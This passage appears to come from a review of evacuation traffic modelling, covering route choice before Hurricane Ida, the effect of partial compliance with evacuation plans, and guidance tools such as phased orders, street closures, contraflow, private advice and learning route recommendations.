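*Testing the Hurricane Evacuation Modeling Package (HEMP)* (Bian, 2025) varied the rule that simulated evacuees use to choose their routes. Its 20 scenarios cover the 72 hours before Hurricane Ida reached Louisiana in August 2021, with evacuees leaving from four parishes in and around New Orleans.

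- Drivers look either for the fastest route or for the one with the lowest "generalised cost", which in this project adds a preference for interstate highways to travel time.
- Drivers either all judge a route's cost correctly or each misjudge it by a random amount.
- The share of drivers with up-to-date traffic information is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent.

Bian added ordinary traffic from the week before and compared the totals with counts from four road detectors. The scenario that matched the counts best overall was the one in which drivers look for the fastest route but misjudge it at random, and half of them are informed. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error per hour.

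| Road | Mean flow (vehicles an hour) | Informed drivers in the best scenario | Its typical error (vehicles an hour) | Rank of the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-55 north | 851 | 70% | 531 | 13th of 20 |
| I-10 east | 1,446 | 50% | 603 | 1st |
| I-10 west | 1,645 | 50% | 683 | 1st |
| US-90 west | 769 | 30% | 257 | 12th |

On each road, the best-fitting scenario had drivers looking for the fastest route, with random misjudgements. But the typical errors are a third to three-fifths of the average flow, and the scenario that fit best overall did poorly on two of the four roads. On I-10 west, the error was 879 vehicles an hour with 30 percent of drivers informed, 683 with 50 percent and 840 with 70 percent. A real effect of information would probably change more smoothly, so chance in the simulation may partly explain which scenario fit best overall.

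Much of the error is probably unrelated to routes. The simulation had too little traffic on I-55 and I-10 west on the last day, perhaps because people from outside the four parishes were also leaving. On US-90, many scenarios produced almost the same traffic, so the counts there were of little use in distinguishing them.

The preference for interstates is the project's closest test of habit. When Bian compared six-hour totals, the scenarios that combined this preference with random misjudgements fitted worst, taking the last five places on all four roads. This is weak evidence that drivers care about time rather than cling to big highways, because the preference worsened the fit only a little when drivers judged costs correctly, and one such scenario fitted the six-hour totals on I-55 best.

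None of the 20 scenarios is a full equilibrium, which, as Bian notes, may assume more experience of the roads than evacuees have.

### Close to an equilibrium, or worse?

The clearest evidence for habit and crowding predates smartphones. A 2005 review cited by Robinson and Khattak found that, during Hurricanes Georges and Floyd in the late 1990s, emergency managers could not direct traffic from overloaded routes to nearby roads that carried little or none. At an equilibrium, drivers would already have moved to those roads if they were faster. Drivers in an equilibrium over time also foresee the queues, but almost 60 percent of those who left Charleston, South Carolina, before Floyd needed over five hours more than they had expected, according to figures that Robinson and Khattak quote in their simulation study.

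By the time of Irma, most surveyed evacuees had a tool that could show them a faster road, and phone data show that traffic from Miami spread over many highways. Together with the results for Ida, this makes it plausible that recent evacuees behave roughly like selfish optimisers where their phones work and there is a real alternative route. The evidence does not show that they reach an equilibrium. An app's directions cannot account for how many people will leave in the next few hours, and in the US-460 simulation a small road filled quickly when many drivers got the same advice.

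Better information alone can remove delays caused by habit, but not those caused by drivers selfishly choosing their own fastest routes, so guidance should depend on which is the cause. Phone location data could settle the question if researchers followed cars road by road rather than only from zone to zone. They would compare travel times for drivers who left the same place at the same hour for the same destination by different roads. Similar times would point to a selfish equilibrium, while a jammed interstate beside a side road that was hours faster would point to habit.

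## How much does an evacuation plan lose when some people ignore it?

A good evacuation plan can keep most of its benefit when a minority of drivers ignore its routes, and a badly designed plan may even work better when some drivers ignore it. Departure schedules that fill a road to capacity are easier to disrupt, because a few early cars are enough to start a queue. The evidence comes from calculations and from simulations in which researchers vary how many people comply.

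### When half the drivers comply

In the example of the two roads out of town, the mean time is 60 minutes when drivers choose selfishly and 50 minutes under the best plan, which puts 2,000 of the 4,000 cars on the back road. If only 1,000 of those 2,000 drivers comply, the highway takes 50 minutes and the mean is 52.5, so the plan still achieves three quarters of the possible saving.

If a share c of the 2,000 drivers comply, the mean in minutes is

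60 − 10 × (1 − (1 − c)²).

The loss therefore grows with the square of the share of drivers who ignore their route. If 10 percent ignore it, the plan loses 1 percent of its gain, and if 30 percent do, it loses 9 percent. The first few drivers to do so cause little harm because, at the optimum, a driver who moves to the highway saves 20 minutes and delays the other drivers there by a total of 20 minutes.

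Each driver who complies could still save time by switching to the highway, 10 minutes if half the drivers comply and 20 if all do. The incentive to ignore the plan is therefore strongest at full compliance, when the plan works best.

### When ignoring the plan helps

In the 5,000-car version of the example, everyone saved ten minutes when 1,000 drivers gave up their habit of taking the highway. Everyone would save the same ten minutes if those drivers ignored a plan that sent all the cars down the highway.

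Yuan, Han and colleagues, in *Does Non-Compliance with Route/Destination Assignment Compromise Evacuation Efficiency?*, found a similar effect in simulations of two real road networks. In both networks, the evacuation did not suffer when some drivers ignored their assigned routes and destinations. What they call "sensible" non-compliance helped, because drivers left the crowded official routes for parallel streets and other roads with room. They suspect the cause is the usual planning method, which assigns routes and destinations by the zone where people live.

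However, the drivers who ignored the plan were well informed. Pel, Huibregtse and two colleagues review this work in *Optimizing Evacuation Instructions while anticipating Traveler Compliance Behavior* (2010) and report that these drivers took user-equilibrium routes to the nearest destination. The drivers therefore avoided queues that real evacuees might not foresee.

Ignoring an optimal plan cannot improve the total, since the planner would already have made any change that helped. *A Generic Method to Optimize Instructions for the Control of Evacuations*, by Huibregtse, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, comes close to this case. It searches for the best departure times, destinations and routes for Walcheren, a Dutch peninsula with about 120,000 inhabitants, before an imagined flood that crosses it in six hours. Each person who reaches safety at time t adds e^(−0.1t) to the plan's score. If t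 is in hours, as the size of the scores suggests, someone who arrives after one hour counts as 0.90 and someone who arrives after five hours as 0.61.

| Instructions | Compliance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised plan | Full | about 65,000 |
| Optimised plan | Partial | 55,000 to 62,000 |
| None | – | about 42,000 |
| Simple rules | Full | about 27,000 |

Partial compliance lowered the score by 5 to 15 percent, which Pel and Huibregtse describe as a fall in the number of people who arrive in time. This is consistent with the results of Yuan and colleagues because their plans had left useful roads half empty, while the optimised plan for Walcheren had far fewer such mistakes for drivers to correct.

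The quality of the plan mattered more than compliance with it. The simple rules send everyone to the nearest exit by the quickest route, at times chosen so that no queue forms. Following these rules exactly was worse than having no instructions. The optimised plan kept between 57 and 87 percent of its advantage over no instructions when people only partly followed it. Huibregtse later warned in *Evacuation in the Netherlands is not pointless* (2013) that instructions will probably have little effect if planners ignore uncertainty about behaviour. These scores suggest a smaller loss, at least for Walcheren.

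### The wrong time or the wrong road

Pel and Huibregtse studied Walcheren again to separate compliance with departure times from compliance with routes and destinations. This time, people have eight hours to leave by a motorway or one of three smaller roads.

A share γ of evacuees leave when told. The others leave when they prefer, and their departures follow an S-shaped curve, with few at first and then a rush. Everyone starts out on the assigned route but reconsiders at each junction, using current travel times. A driver switches only if another route is faster by at least a set percentage and a set number of minutes.

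Pel, Bliemer and Hoogendoorn (2011), in *Modelling Traveller Behaviour under Emergency Evacuation Conditions*, give a simpler version of the route rule. Drivers compare routes by

travel time × (1 + ω × share of the route that departs from the instructions).

If ω is 0.3, drivers treat a 40-minute route that departs from the instructions for half its length as if it took 46 minutes. If ω is zero, they take whichever route seems fastest, and if ω is very large, they never switch from the instructed route.

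On Walcheren, when compliance was fairly high, most of the loss came from people ignoring their assigned routes and destinations. Drivers told to take slower roads switched to faster ones that were already full. Queues then spread from the fast roads, while the slow ones stayed underused for the whole evacuation.

Departure times mattered more when compliance was low. Because most people left in the rush, all the roads were underused at first and overloaded later. Choosing a different road then made little difference because few roads had spare room.

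Pel and colleagues found the opposite order in a test on a small invented network, where 10,000 cars flee a flood that starts to cut roads after an hour and a half. When compliance was high, the loss came from people ignoring their departure times. Ignoring routes added to the loss only when compliance was low. They explain that route guidance matters more when the roads are busy, whereas Pel and Huibregtse argued the opposite in their study of Walcheren.

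Both explanations can hold, depending on whether any road still has spare capacity when the main roads fill up. So a planner can't assume that one kind of compliance always matters more, and would have to test both on the local network. None of these compliance settings came from observed evacuations, and Pel and colleagues acknowledge that such models lack adequate data for calibration.

### Planning for low compliance

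Pel and Huibregtse also produced plans that account for non-compliance from the start. They repeated their search for the best instructions, but with simulated people who would follow them only in part.

With high compliance, 70 percent of people leave when told, and drivers switch only to a route that is at least 50 percent and 30 minutes faster. With low compliance, 30 percent leave when told, and drivers switch to a route that is at least 10 percent and six minutes faster. The scores in the table are not comparable with the earlier ones because people have more time.

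| Plan made for | Score at high compliance | Score at low compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 77,754 | 73,411 |
| High compliance | 81,428 | 76,080 |
| Low compliance | 80,817 | 80,437 |

When compliance is low, the plan designed for low compliance scores 9.6 percent higher than the plan designed for full compliance. That score is also higher than the one the full-compliance plan gets when compliance is high. Officials on Walcheren could therefore gain more by changing the plan than by persuading people to follow the old one.

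The plan for high compliance mainly improves routes and destinations, while the plan for low compliance mainly improves departure times. The low-compliance plan gets some people to leave in the first few hours, when the roads are quiet, which leaves more room in the later rush for those who ignore the plan.

As expected, each plan does best at the level of compliance it was optimised for, but overestimating compliance loses far more points than underestimating it. A plan for high compliance scores 4,357 points below the best plan if compliance turns out to be low, while a plan for low compliance scores 611 below the best plan if compliance turns out to be high. If these were the only two possibilities, a planner who wanted the highest expected score would prepare for low compliance unless the chance of high compliance was above about 88 percent.

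Noncompliance may lengthen evacuations more in other places. In the two-road example, a planner who expects half the drivers to comply could ask all 4,000 to take the back road, instead of 2,000. If exactly half do so, the result is optimal.

| Share who comply | Mean if 2,000 are asked (minutes) | Mean if 4,000 are asked (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 30% | 54.9 | 51.6 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50 |
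| 70% | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| 100% | 50 | 60 |

Asking everyone to avoid the highway works better when compliance is low, but full compliance would leave it empty and eliminate the gain. The instruction is also hard to defend, because it works only if many people ignore it.

Huibregtse, Flötteröd and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization of evacuation instructions as a fixed-point problem*, set out a general method for finding such instructions.

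1. Calculate the best share of traffic for each turn at each junction, within limits on what drivers will accept.
2. Find the route instructions that bring a model of driver behaviour closest to those shares.
3. Measure compliance in the model, tighten the limits and start again, until the planned and simulated flows match.

The 2011 paper defines compliance at a turn as the fraction of the gap between drivers' preferred share and the instructed share that the instruction closes. Suppose 80 percent of drivers would turn left without guidance, and compliance is one half. The planner can then set the left-turning share anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. The paper describes the method but gives no case study results.

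Any such plan needs a forecast of compliance, and a single regional average may be misleading. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) reports that observed compliance with evacuation orders in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 ranged from 0 to 95 percent between areas.

Many newer models still leave out compliance. Serrano et al. (2026) assume that pedestrians follow guidance, and describe this assumption as common in evacuation modelling. Kim and colleagues allow for uncertainty about how many people need shelter but not about compliance, so their saving of up to 79.3 percent in worst-case evacuation time assumes that everyone follows the plan. Central planning also cut the worst-case shortage of relief supplies at shelters by up to 90.6 percent, so ignoring assigned shelters may worsen supply shortages as well as delay evacuation.

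### Other shelters and school runs

The measured effect of non-compliance also depends on how finely a model divides the population. *Effects of Data Resolution and Human Behavior on Large Scale Evacuation Simulations* (Lu, 2013) simulates the evacuation of Alexandria, Virginia, with 129,215 vehicle trips to 21 shelters near the city boundary. Non-compliant drivers go to their second- or third-best shelter instead of the assigned one. Lu ran the model once with 62 large planning zones and once with 5,657 populated cells, each 90 metres across.

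| Drivers who use the assigned shelter | Zones: time until 80% are safe (minutes) | Zones: safe within 7 hours | Cells: time until 80% are safe (minutes) | Cells: safe within 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 251 | 99.3% | 343 | 89.1% |
| 70% | 253 | 98.9% | 353 | 87.9% |
| 50% | 280 | 96.2% | 353 | 88.1% |
| 30% | 301 | 92.5% | 378 | 86.2% |
| 0% | 342 | 86.5% | 402 | 85.9% |

When nobody follows the plan rather than everybody, the time until 80 percent of people are safe rises by 36 percent with large zones and 17 percent with small cells. According to Lu, this is because a large zone sends thousands of people to a different shelter at once, while the changes from thousands of small cells largely cancel out. In both versions, the evacuation hardly slows down when 30 percent of drivers go elsewhere.

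In *Evacuee Compliance Behavior Analysis using High Resolution Demographic Information* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2014), getting 80 percent of people to safety takes almost an hour longer with no compliance than with full compliance. The paper's conclusion that compliance does not significantly affect the performance of the whole system is therefore too strong. The plan also offers little benefit to lose, because it assigns shelters by distance without optimising for traffic. Even when everyone complies, 11 percent of trips in the detailed model are unfinished after seven hours.

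Some people intend to follow the plan but have something else to do first. *The Importance of Modelling Realistic Human Behaviour When Planning Evacuation Schedules* (Bulumulla, Padgham and colleagues, 2017) adds family pick-ups to an optimised schedule for 38,434 households in the Hawkesbury region near Sydney, during a wildfire in school hours. Some households first collect a child or check on a relative. They then go home and wait for their slot or, if there is no time, join their evacuation route directly.

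They tested 17 combinations of how many households do this, how far they drive and how long they stop. The table shows the combinations with the smallest, middle and largest effects. "Late" means more than ten minutes late, and "longer" means more than ten minutes longer.

| | Smallest effect | Middle | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households making a pick-up | 23% | 30% | 35% |
| Length of stop (minutes) | 35 | 38 | 57 |
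| Maximum distance (km) | 11 | 20 | 29 |
| Households leaving late | 2,726 | 5,723 | 7,682 |
| Households arriving late | 5,427 | 9,051 | 12,482 |
| Households leaving on time but driving longer | 3,041 | 3,667 | 5,073 |

Many of the delays affected people who had followed instructions. In the case with the largest effect, 5,073 households left on time but had a longer drive than planned, and 94 of them arrived between 90 minutes and two hours late. Another 2,342 households that left on time had a shorter drive because fewer others were on the road.

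The clearance time stayed at 9 hours 8 minutes in every case, because the pick-ups did not delay the last arrivals at the busiest exit. Bulumulla and colleagues suggest that planners may be justified in using optimised schedules without modelling such behaviour. But clearance time does not reflect the early delays, which matter in a fire. A quarter of households were safe after about 105 minutes under the original schedule, and after 150 minutes in the worst case.

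Spreading departures over 8 hours 42 minutes also gave the schedule time to absorb disruption. Bulumulla and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people set off within 30 to 60 minutes and just over half made pick-ups. A model without pick-ups needed about 1.5 times the traffic to produce the same clearance times. The Hawkesbury households all try to keep to their slots, so the simulation does not show what would happen if many left early to beat the queue.

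### Schedules with no spare capacity

*A Constraint Programming Approach for Non-Preemptive Evacuation Scheduling* (2015) notes that evacuees may decide to take another road at a fork, so planners can limit route changes by removing forks. But this doesn't keep people at home until their slot, and a tight schedule is most vulnerable to people leaving at the wrong time.

In the earlier example, zones A and B each have 1,000 cars. A's leave in the first hour and B's in the second, filling their shared exit to its capacity of 1,000 cars an hour. In the Virginia survey, 8 percent of respondents said they would leave with the first group instead of waiting. If 80 of B's cars do so, spread evenly over the first hour, 1,080 cars reach the exit in that hour and a queue starts to form immediately.

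If a queue cuts the outflow by 10 percent, to 900 cars an hour, the queue never clears while people are still setting out. The last car gets out after 2.22 hours instead of two, as late as if all 2,000 cars had left at the start, even though 96 percent of drivers kept to their slots. Their compliance still reduces the total time spent queueing from 2,222 vehicle-hours to about 300.

A planner could instead schedule only 900 cars an hour and give each zone 67 minutes. The same 80 early cars would raise the flow to 972 an hour, which the exit can handle without a queue. The clearance time is again 2.22 hours, but nobody waits on the road. The spare capacity adds 13 minutes to the evacuation if everyone complies, and avoids about 300 vehicle-hours of queueing if 8 percent of zone B leave early.

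Larger margins add more to the clearance time than they save. Excluding undecided people, the survey is consistent with at most 30 percent of zone B leaving early. To leave room for that many, the planner would have to schedule only 769 cars an hour, and the evacuation would take 2.6 hours, longer than if everyone left at once and queued. When many people are likely to leave early, a planner who needs a short clearance time should therefore accept some queueing.

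## How can guidance be designed for evacuees who follow their own interest?

Guidance is most likely to work for self-interested evacuees when following it already benefits them, or when the road network offers no better choice. Officials have used phased evacuation orders, contraflow and opened shoulders before real hurricanes. The evidence for computed street closures, near-best routes, selective traffic information and recommendations updated using drivers' choices still comes from models.

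### Orders by zone

Louisiana's evacuation plan for the southeast of the state has three phases, which start 50, 40 and 30 hours before tropical-storm-force winds reach the coast. Plaquemines Parish, south of New Orleans, tells residents that the first phase is for those most vulnerable to wind and water, including offshore workers, people on boats, on coastal islands and in low-lying areas, and people with special medical needs. The later phases extend inland to metropolitan New Orleans.

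The NHC normally issues hurricane warnings 36 hours before such winds, so the first two phases start before there is a warning. Coastal residents have to act on a less certain forecast than people in the city, and will more often leave unnecessarily.

A freeway with two outbound lanes can carry 26,000 to 30,000 cars in the ten hours between phases, at the flows Wolshon suggested for evacuations. But the phases may overlap, as departures from the coast and from further inland did before Hurricane Rita.

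New Orleans needs the early hours for residents who cannot drive out. The city's plan assumes at least 72 hours' notice (WWNO, 2022). The city would move 35,000 to 40,000 people, particularly those without cars or with medical needs, and have them all out 30 hours before the winds arrive, ideally before the state starts contraflow. Drivers who leave before their phase can slow the vehicles carrying these people.

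Five counties around Houston use four evacuation zones: Coastal, A, B and C. Each has a level of storm-surge risk and a place in the order of departure, according to Click2Houston's *Hurricane evacuation routes* (2026). Florida's lettered zones also follow surge risk, but evacuation orders there mainly specify who should leave, as they did in Pinellas County before Helene and Milton.

An evacuation order without enforcement only gives households information. Officials can tell people that their homes may flood and when to leave, but a household assigned a late slot still gets out sooner by leaving early. A barrier or a ramp meter (a traffic light that limits how fast cars enter a motorway) removes that advantage by making early cars wait at the entrance.

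Guidance that persuades people in safe homes to stay also serves their own interest. A household outside the surge zones gains little safety by leaving and may spend a day in traffic. The Houston-Galveston Area Council therefore advises residents to leave only if they live in a surge zone and officials order them out, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Houston evacuation routes, zones by zip code for 2026 hurricane season*. Gulf Coast Water Authority's *Evacuation Routes* likewise advises people to learn their zone to avoid unnecessary trips.

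Evacuation information can be distributed cheaply. After Rita, officials sent it out with electricity bills, according to the Texas Transportation Institute. Such mailings might also help people who do not know that an order applies to them, which was true of 44 percent of those under orders before Ian. Shadow evacuation around Houston halved between Rita and Ike, although Ike was also a weaker storm.

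People outside the zones may still be in danger. The zones are based on storm surge, but Hurricane Harvey flooded much of Houston with rain in 2017. Officials who tell people outside the zones to stay also need to be confident that rain and wind won't endanger them.

### Closing streets

Drivers may pay little attention to advice about routes. Seekircher cites a survey of households after Hurricane Ivan in which fewer than 4 percent would follow official instructions on routes and more than 90 percent preferred a familiar road. Seekircher therefore looked for streets to close so that the routes drivers choose for themselves become good ones. Closing streets is an extreme form of lowering road capacities in advance.

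In a small example, three cars leave a network where each stretch of street lets one car through per time step. Two start on one street and the third on another. Their fastest routes share a stretch, so the third car waits two steps and the last car gets out after five. If police close the turn on the third car's route, its driver takes a slightly longer route with no queue, and everyone is out after four steps. The diverted driver also gets out sooner, because the original choice of route ignored the queue.

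For whole districts, Seekircher first tried dividing the streets into sub-networks with one exit each.

1. Assign every stretch of street to an exit, so that the stretches for each exit form a connected area, and close the links between areas.
2. Let drivers take their preferred routes within their area, and record the longest time anyone needs from each stretch to its exit.
3. Assign the stretches again so that the recorded times add up to as little as possible. Any pairing of a stretch and an exit that the program has not yet tried counts as zero, which encourages the program to try it.
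4. Stop when the recorded times no longer change, or after 25 rounds, and keep the division with the shortest clearance time.

Seekircher's results for one arrangement of 800 cars in each of nine cities imply that sub-networks shortened the clearance time by about 18 percent on average. The reduction ranged from 7 percent in Auckland to 28 percent in Paris and Lima.

Losing exits slows an evacuation more when the streets are divided into sub-networks. When Seekircher removed a quarter of the exits at random and divided the streets again, clearance took 44 percent longer on average, compared with 36 percent when no streets were closed. In a real evacuation, an accident could block an exit after the barriers were up, and everyone in that exit's sub-network would be stuck until officials moved them.

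Seekircher's second method closes individual turns. The program works out each driver's preferred route, closes the turns whose closure would shorten the evacuation most, and lets the drivers choose again. It repeats this until it finds no more turns to close. On small and medium networks with 500 or 700 cars, this method did better than the sub-networks. In the other cases, the two methods did about equally well.

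Either way, officials have to put up the barriers. The table shows how many turns or links the second method closed for 500 cars, and how many closures were enough for the same clearance time when Seekircher also minimised their number.

| City | Turns and links in the network | Closed for the shortest time | Closed when also minimising the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 126 | 40 | 26 |
| Stockholm | 131 | 52 | no result within three hours |
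| Paris | 133 | 36 | 32 |
| Sydney | 126 | 19 | 8 |
| Melbourne | 164 | 47 | 25 |
| Auckland | 168 | 35 | 23 |
| Lima | 250 | 43 | 18 |
| New York | 303 | 63 | 25 |
| Dubai | 254 | 55 | 6 |

One barrier can make several of these closures, because the model counts each turn out of a street separately. Even so, some gains hardly justify the work. With 800 cars in New York, 54 closures shorten the evacuation from 14 steps to 13, saving nine seconds. In Auckland, going from 14 closures to 17 saves three steps. Crews would take longer to place the barriers than any of these evacuations lasts, so the results matter only if similar percentage gains hold for much larger evacuations.

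Closures may not help when the roads are very full. Seekircher divided the number of cars by the number that all the road stretches together could pass in one time step. Closures helped most when this ratio was 1 or 2. At 3, they usually made the evacuation longer, although heavy computing limited the number of tests. Once every exit has a queue, there is no idle road left to send drivers to. Closures can even lengthen the evacuation, because the program chooses each round of them without accounting for how drivers will respond in the next.

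Road closures can also keep routes confluent, but confluent routes slowed the simulated Hawkesbury-Nepean evacuation when there was no contraflow. Barriers also obstruct ambulances and parents collecting children.

### Contraflow, shoulders and the empty roads north

Contraflow adds outbound lanes to the road that most drivers would choose anyway, so it does not depend on them following route advice. On a freeway with two lanes each way, Wolshon's rates imply that it would raise outbound flow from 2,600–3,000 cars an hour to 4,600–5,400. If crews had to stop outbound traffic for two hours to set it up, the extra lanes would take about two and a half hours to make up for the lost flow.

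The larger problem is that contraflow requires long notice. Louisiana can start it only if conditions meet several triggers at least 72 hours before landfall, according to KFF Health News. A storm that strengthens close to the coast may not meet them in time. In 2022 the legislature created a task force to study the contraflow plan, because the evacuation before Hurricane Ida had taken so long. By 2024 contraflow was becoming less of an option for New Orleans, according to Axios' *Contraflow is dying as a New Orleans hurricane evacuation option* (2024).

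Contraflow also needs local cooperation, because cars reach the freeway on local roads. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Catastrophic Hurricane Evacuation Plan Evaluation* found in 2006 that all five Gulf Coast states had contraflow plans, but county plans often did not account for them.

Florida opened the shoulders of parts of Interstates 4 and 75 to traffic before Irma. A shoulder adds less capacity than two reversed lanes, but the inbound side stays free for supplies and emergency vehicles. However, broken-down cars have nowhere to pull over, and breakdowns blocked lanes before Rita.

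Sometimes existing roads have spare capacity. A state transport official told WWNO (2022) that before Hurricane Ida, Interstate 10 was backed up for hours to the east and west of New Orleans, while Interstates 55 and 59 to the north were "wide open". Bian's detector counts fit this account, with about half as many cars an hour on I-55 as on I-10 west.

Good information may be enough to move drivers to an empty road, since they sacrifice nothing by switching. But people on I-10 may have had relatives or hotel rooms in Texas or Florida, and such people need advice about roads before they choose a destination. Axios reported that in 2024 the same official encouraged evacuees to consider Shreveport, Ruston and Monroe, all in northern Louisiana.

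### Routes only slightly slower than the best

Where every road is busy, an optimal plan can require some drivers to take a much slower route. Planners can limit that sacrifice by ruling out excessive detours when they look for the system optimum. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 model by Jahn, Möhring, Schulz and Stier-Moses that does this.

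The example of two roads out of town shows how much such a limit adds to travel time. The highway takes 20 + x/100 minutes when x of the 4,000 cars use it, and the back road always takes 60. Under the limit, the planner sends cars by the back road only while it is at most a set percentage slower than the highway.

| Limit on the extra time | Cars on back road | Highway (minutes) | Mean (minutes) | Share of the possible saving |
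|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 5% | 286 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 27% |
| 10% | 545 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 50 | 52.5 | 75% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 40 | 50 | 100% |

A plan that limits detours to 10 percent achieves almost half of the possible saving. Drivers on the back road lose about five and a half minutes compared with the highway, and few drivers could be sure of such a small difference during an evacuation.

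The result depends on which travel times the planner compares. On empty roads, the back road takes three times as long as the highway, so a limit based on those times would rule out the back road, even though the two roads take the same time once everyone is on the highway.

### Choosing what drivers know

Officials can also influence selfish drivers by deciding what to tell them, which economists call information design. Suppose the back road in the same town is equally likely to take 40 or 60 minutes on any given day, and only officials know which. If officials say nothing, drivers expect 50 minutes, and 1,000 of them take the back road. If officials tell everyone the actual time, 2,000 drivers take it when it is fast and none when it is slow.

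Officials could instead send private advice, recommending the back road to 1,600 randomly chosen drivers when it is fast and to 800 when it is slow. A driver who receives this recommendation knows that the back road is twice as likely to be fast as slow, so expects it to take 46.7 minutes. The highway would take 44 minutes when the back road is fast and 52 when it is slow, which also averages 46.7 for this driver, who therefore gains nothing by ignoring the advice. Drivers advised to take the highway expect it to be about three minutes faster than the back road.

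| What drivers know | Mean, back road fast (minutes) | Mean, back road slow (minutes) | Mean overall (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Everything | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Private advice only | 42.4 | 53.6 | 48 |
| System optimum | 37.5 | 50 | 43.8 |

Private advice saves two minutes on average, without forcing or lying to anyone. It works only while drivers cannot find out the back road's condition, which a navigation app would show. Drivers also have to understand how officials choose whom to advise and believe that officials keep to that method, which is a lot to expect in a rare emergency. Withholding what officials know about a road would be especially hard to defend if the road was dangerous as well as slow.

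### Paying for the slow road

A charge on the highway or a payment for using the back road could produce the same traffic as an optimal plan. Seekircher considers charges on particular roads impractical in an evacuation. People fleeing for their safety would also have to pay them.

At the optimum for the original two roads, each of the 2,000 drivers on the back road takes 20 minutes longer than a driver on the highway. If everyone values an hour at $30, a payment of $10 per car makes up the difference. The payments total $20,000, which equals the value of the 667 hours that the plan saves. Someone would have to fund the payments and check which road each car took. A household in danger may also value its time at far more than $30 an hour, and a flat payment would mostly attract people with little money to the slower road.

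Rewards in kind may be more practical. In the Hampton Roads survey, more drivers said they would take a suggested route if the road sign also listed petrol, food and lodging. Officials already have reasons to supply these services. The Texas Transportation Institute describes how Texas officials worked with the oil and gas industry after Rita to keep fuel available along evacuation routes.

### Guidance that learns during the evacuation

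Planners do not know in advance how many drivers will take the routes they recommend. The program that Guo and colleagues designed learns this from the routes people take, and changes its recommendations every 15 minutes. Travellers either take the recommended route or fall back on their usual one, which is the route to the same destination that would be quickest on empty roads. The probability that a traveller complies with a route recommendation is

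1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)),

where the score s depends on four things. In the main tests,

s = −0.2 − 2.0 × extra time + 1.1 × familiarity + 1.0 × past performance − 0.7 × congestion.

Extra time is how much longer the recommended route is expected to take than the usual one, in quarter-hours. Familiarity and past performance range from 0 to 1, and congestion is measured as traffic relative to capacity along the route. When the two routes are equally fast, 65 percent of travellers comply if familiarity and congestion are both 0.5 and past performance is 0.6. With the same values, compliance falls to 48 percent if the recommended route is five minutes slower and to 20 percent if it is 15 minutes slower.

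The program has to estimate these weights. It starts with 3,000 different estimates and, after each period, relies more on those that best predicted the routes people took. It can improve the estimates only by recommending something other than the usual route, because otherwise people who follow the advice and people who ignore it do the same thing. It also estimates whether there has been an incident on the road. Before any emergency, it is trained on simulated evacuations using reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually shifts towards the choices that led to better results.

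Guo and colleagues tested it on part of the Eastern Massachusetts highway network. Four groups start with 1,053 people each, more join over three hours, and each group has three routes. The groups' usual routes all share one road, where an incident can cut capacity by 80 percent and multiply travel time by 3.5. They score an evacuation by its total travel time plus a penalty of 5 hours for each person still on the road at the end and 20 hours for each person who has not left.

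They compared the program with nine simpler rules in 1,000 simulated evacuations.

| How the planner recommends routes | Mean cost (hours) | Mean of the costliest 5% (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns, and plans for all three hours | 3,318 | 3,571 |
| Plans one period at a time, knowing how people comply | 3,505 | 3,770 |
| The same, also knowing the state of the road | 3,505 | 3,762 |
| Plans one period at a time, and learns | 3,529 | 3,803 |
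| Makes one plan and repeats it | 3,542 | 3,807 |
| Plans one period at a time, without learning | 3,550 | 3,828 |
| Favours routes with shorter predicted times | 6,902 | 12,795 |
| Divides people equally among the routes | 7,981 | 15,123 |
| Divides people at random | 8,260 | 18,658 |
| Recommends only the usual routes | 27,020 | 64,930 |

The program's mean cost is 88 percent below the cost when everyone takes the usual route. The single fixed plan achieves 99 percent of that saving, so most of the benefit comes from sending people around the shared road. Learning and planning ahead add only about 1 percent to the saving, but this makes the cost about 6 percent lower than under the fixed plan.

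Planning ahead helps more than knowing how people will respond. A planner who knows the true weights but looks only at current departures leaves 230 people on the road after three hours, compared with 203 for the program. That planner sends 40 percent of people by the longest route and recommends the usual one to almost nobody. The program recommends the longest route to 17 percent and the usual one to 9 percent.

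Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of learning by training versions of the program that did not update their initial beliefs. Learning reduced the mean cost by 2.8 to 3.3 percent and left 17 to 21 fewer people on the road. It helped at least as much when the initial beliefs were poor as when they were accurate.

The test favours guidance because each group has a bypass only about half a percent longer than its usual route, or nine seconds on a half-hour drive. Where the only alternative is a small country road, as on US-460 in Virginia, even perfect advice could do little. Travellers on their usual routes also ignore the queue and would often save time by switching, so the 88 percent does not measure the harm done by selfishness.

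A real planner would know less than the simulated one, who sees everyone's chosen route and exact travel times after every period. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Transportation found little traffic-monitoring equipment in most rural areas along the Gulf Coast outside Florida. Phones now provide much of the missing traffic data, but Texas evacuees have reported losing service while evacuating.

### Who waits and who takes the slow road

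Louisiana sends the people in the most danger first, but that order may not be the fastest. *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* proves that, in a model where speed depends only on how many cars are on the roads, total delay is smallest when the people nearest the exits leave first. Their trips are short, so they soon clear the roads for everyone else.

When homes are spread evenly over a compact area, the best rule is for everyone within a certain distance of an exit to leave at once and everyone else to wait for a single later start. In simulations of a flood on Amager, an island district of Copenhagen with about 230,000 residents, controlling departures in a similar way reduced total queueing by an average of 27 percent.

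An example from the same paper, with units added here, shows the conflict with safety. Three groups of equal size live 1, 10 and 19 kilometres from the exit. If they all leave together, traffic stops completely. If they leave one after another, their drives take 1.5, 15 and 28.5 minutes.

| Order | Nearest group safe (minutes) | Middle group safe (minutes) | Farthest group safe (minutes) | Mean (minutes) |
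|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 1.5 | 16.5 | 45 | 21 |
| Farthest first | 45 | 43.5 | 28.5 | 39 |

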